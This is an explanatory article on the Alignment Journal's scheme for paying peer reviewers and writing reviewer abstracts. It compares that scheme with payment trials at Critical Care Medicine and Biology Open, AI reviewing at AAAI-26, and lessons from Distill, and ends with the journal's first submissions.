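In *An Alignment Journal* (April 2026), Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues set out a tentative schedule for paying reviewers. The base payment is $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, and it doubles for an excellent review. Reviewers also get $100 for each week they submit ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract, a short public assessment of an accepted paper for prospective readers.

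For a 20-page paper, the basic fee is $500. A standard review that arrives a week early earns $600. An excellent review that arrives two weeks early earns $1,000 for the review and $200 for speed, and writing the abstract brings the total to $1,500. The schedule rewards quality more than speed, since an editor's rating of "excellent" adds $500, as much as five weeks of speed bonus.

The founders thought it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 per paper. By their estimate, a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, mostly before submission, and journals that charge open-access fees often set them at $1,000 to $5,000. Two excellent reviews of a 20-page paper, both delivered two weeks early, would cost $2,700 including the abstract, so an average of $3,000 leaves room for longer papers or a third reviewer.

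Paying reviewers by the page could tempt an editor on a tight budget to favour short papers. The founders are not very concerned about this, because long papers take more of a reviewer's time, which is easy to waste when reviewers are unpaid.

The reviewer abstract is meant to make some of the work in a confidential review available to readers, who otherwise never see most of it. One reviewer draws on the whole discussion to describe the paper's contribution, its weaknesses, its relation to earlier work and who should read it. The suggested length is 150 to 500 words, and the reviewer is instructed to name specific deficiencies instead of giving an overall verdict. Authors don't have to endorse the abstract, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't get an objectionable passage changed.

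In one early example, Daniel Herrmann explained a paper by Abram Demski about when a decision-making procedure would trust itself. He set out its two main results plainly, then warned that the formalism was dense, that the theorems needed strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. This is a modest form of distillation. It helps readers with a difficult paper at a cost of $300, but a few paragraphs can't rebuild the paper's ideas the way a Distill article tried to.

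The organisers first offered to pay for reviews and reviewer abstracts at ODYSSEY, the second ILIAD conference, held in Berkeley in August 2025. The rates were $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, plus the abstract, the cost was about $850 per paper, less than a third of what the Alignment Journal expects to spend.

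At ODYSSEY, reviewers wrote these abstracts and authors mostly accepted them. The organisers had worried about conflict between reviewers and authors but found very little. The conference is weak evidence about payment, because by April 2026 the organisers had neither sent the money nor asked reviewers how they felt about it. Reviewers delivered their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. The founders wondered whether to also tie pay to the later discussion, but recognised that the conference deadline might explain the early speed.

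A comparison with the first ILIAD proceedings doesn't isolate the effect of money either. The organisers took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers and found the work "an onerous burden". They had assigned reviews to submitting authors at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. Matching reviewers to papers more carefully could have improved the second issue even without payment.

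### Trials at two other journals

The medical journal Critical Care Medicine ran a more careful test. From September 2023 to March 2024, it alternated two-week periods of offering reviewers $250 with periods of offering nothing. Cotton, Alam and colleagues reported the results in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*. With the offer, 206 of 414 invitations led to a completed review (49.8%), compared with 127 of 301 without it (42.2%). Reviews took about 11 days with the offer and 12 without.

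The gains were small for the money. At the unpaid rate, the 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews, so the journal spent $51,500 to get roughly 31 more, about $1,600 each. An editor who needed 100 reviews would have to send about 201 invitations with the offer of payment and 237 without it. The statistical evidence for any difference is fairly weak, and the true effect could be close to zero.

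In *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues estimated that paying every reviewer would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year. They found no difference in review quality. The median score was 75 out of 100 in both groups, but editors had scored only 205 of the 333 reviews. Three of the five authors held editorial posts at the journal. The blog NeuroDojo (2025) quoted Trevor Branch's view that the results "don't exactly motivate journals to pay reviewers".

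Biology Open, a journal run by The Company of Biologists, improved much more with a different system. It signs contracts with reviewers in advance and pays them £220 a manuscript only if the review is good enough and on time. After a pilot in 2024, it made this the default for new submissions in 2025. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reported that the average time to a first decision was 5.5 working days under the new system and 37.7 under the old one. Reviewers accepted 67% of invitations, up from 23%, and 98% of those who accepted finished the review, up from 87%.

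Payment probably explains only part of this. The journal also introduced a fixed timetable and a pool of people who had already agreed to review quickly. Such people would be more likely to accept an invitation even without a fee. Manuscripts also weren't assigned to the pool at random. Gorelick (2026) reports in *Biology Open 2025* that manuscripts still went through ordinary review when nobody in the pool had the right expertise, and those may have been harder to find reviewers for anyway.

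Gorelick, the journal's editor-in-chief, argued that a steady acceptance rate of 33% to 35% showed that faster review was no less rigorous. The steady rate is reassuring, but a journal could accept the same share of papers while missing more errors. Gorelick was more cautious about whether the new system had caused a 15% rise in submissions. The publisher has let the system continue through 2026.

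The 2024 pilot also showed how much it costs to organise payments. *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), gives a total of £50,000 to £60,000. Reviewers received £16,820, about a third. Most of the rest went on staff and system development, and £5,815 went on legal fees. Critics on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, put the cost at over £2,000 a manuscript and estimated that a longer-running scheme would cost £500 to £1,000 each. They also pointed out that the editors who rated the reviews knew which ones the journal had paid for.

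The Alignment Journal shares some of the features that seem to have helped Biology Open. Researchers can register as reviewers and nominate themselves for a particular paper, which should make willing experts easier to find. Its proposed fees are well above those in either trial, so neither trial shows how reviewers would respond to $1,500. Payment may also matter more at a new journal, since the founders hope a fee will reassure experts who suspect that reviewing for it would waste their time.

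Paying for excellence could discourage scientists from reviewing, a risk that a flat fee avoids. Zaharie and Seeber, in *Are non-monetary rewards effective in attracting peer reviewers?*, found that when a reward depended on performance, 60% fewer scientists were willing to review than when there was no reward. The most productive researchers were among those most discouraged. The result may not apply to payment, because that reward wasn't money and Biology Open found plenty of people willing to review under conditional payment. The Alignment Journal's founders share the general worry that pay could crowd out goodwill, and say they will change or scrap the scheme if it does harm.

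The founders also worry that editors might reward their friends, that reviewers might dispute their grades or suspect that favourable reviews pay better, and that outsiders might see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some reviewers, including many government employees and foreign students on certain visas, can't accept a fee. The journal intends to let them direct the fee to a non-profit, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

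AI could weaken the case for paying people for routine checks. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review for less than $1 a paper. People surveyed afterwards rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. The AI reviewers were weaker at judging novelty and significance, which is much of what a reviewer abstract has to convey. The Alignment Journal will allow AI use by its reviewers, who remain responsible for what they submit.

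### What the journal takes from Distill

The founders wrote that Distill's post-mortem was "well taken" and made several choices that avoid Distill's most labor-intensive work. They planned no interactive articles because they thought these took a lot of effort for a modest benefit. Authors can submit a paper in any format, and staff would convert it for the web after acceptance, possibly with a version of Distill's own template. The founders said they might launch with plain PDFs, since authors demand very accurate conversions and AI tools still handle layout poorly.

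These choices suit a journal of theorems and conceptual arguments, which readers can usually follow without animated diagrams. They also mean that the Alignment Journal has avoided Distill's production problem mainly by publishing a different kind of article.

The founders promised a later post on the lessons of Distill. They had published five posts by 22 October 2026, none of them devoted to those lessons, though the fifth, by MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, includes a survey of earlier projects.

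The journal's acceptance criteria allow for explanatory work, including "insightful translational and synthesis work" that isn't new in the traditional sense, if it is correct, advances the understanding of intelligent systems and is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Editors will reject surveys without deep synthesis. They would probably also reject even a very clear introduction to a standard machine learning method, unless it contained something alignment researchers needed.

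The rules are even stricter for interpretability, one of Distill's main subjects. Editors will reject a paper that reports what researchers found inside a model unless it also makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish. More generally, a paper's claim must be important independently of any particular model or dataset. Many of Distill's detailed studies of individual networks would have difficulty meeting that standard. The organisers of the ILIAD proceedings had already decided to avoid almost all interpretability work because they thought it had good venues elsewhere. Researchers outside Anthropic who want to explain interpretability findings visually therefore remain more likely to use VISxAI or their own websites.

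### The first submissions

The Alignment Journal first invited selected authors to submit, then opened submissions to everyone in October 2026, as planned. On 22 October, its home page listed four papers under review and no published papers. The journal promised to pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, but gave no amounts. It now called the reviewer abstract a "review summary".

The four papers needed nine reviewers and had three. Two, one on using a panel of AI agents to approve another agent's actions and one on the dangers of optimising for imperfect goals, had none. A critical review of methods for controlling superintelligent AI had two of the three it needed. As a review, it is the closest of the four to distillation. These figures are from the day the journal announced open submissions, which is too early to show whether the fees attract reviewers. The founders have promised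 to publish turnaround times, reviewer workloads and authors' satisfaction, and hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.
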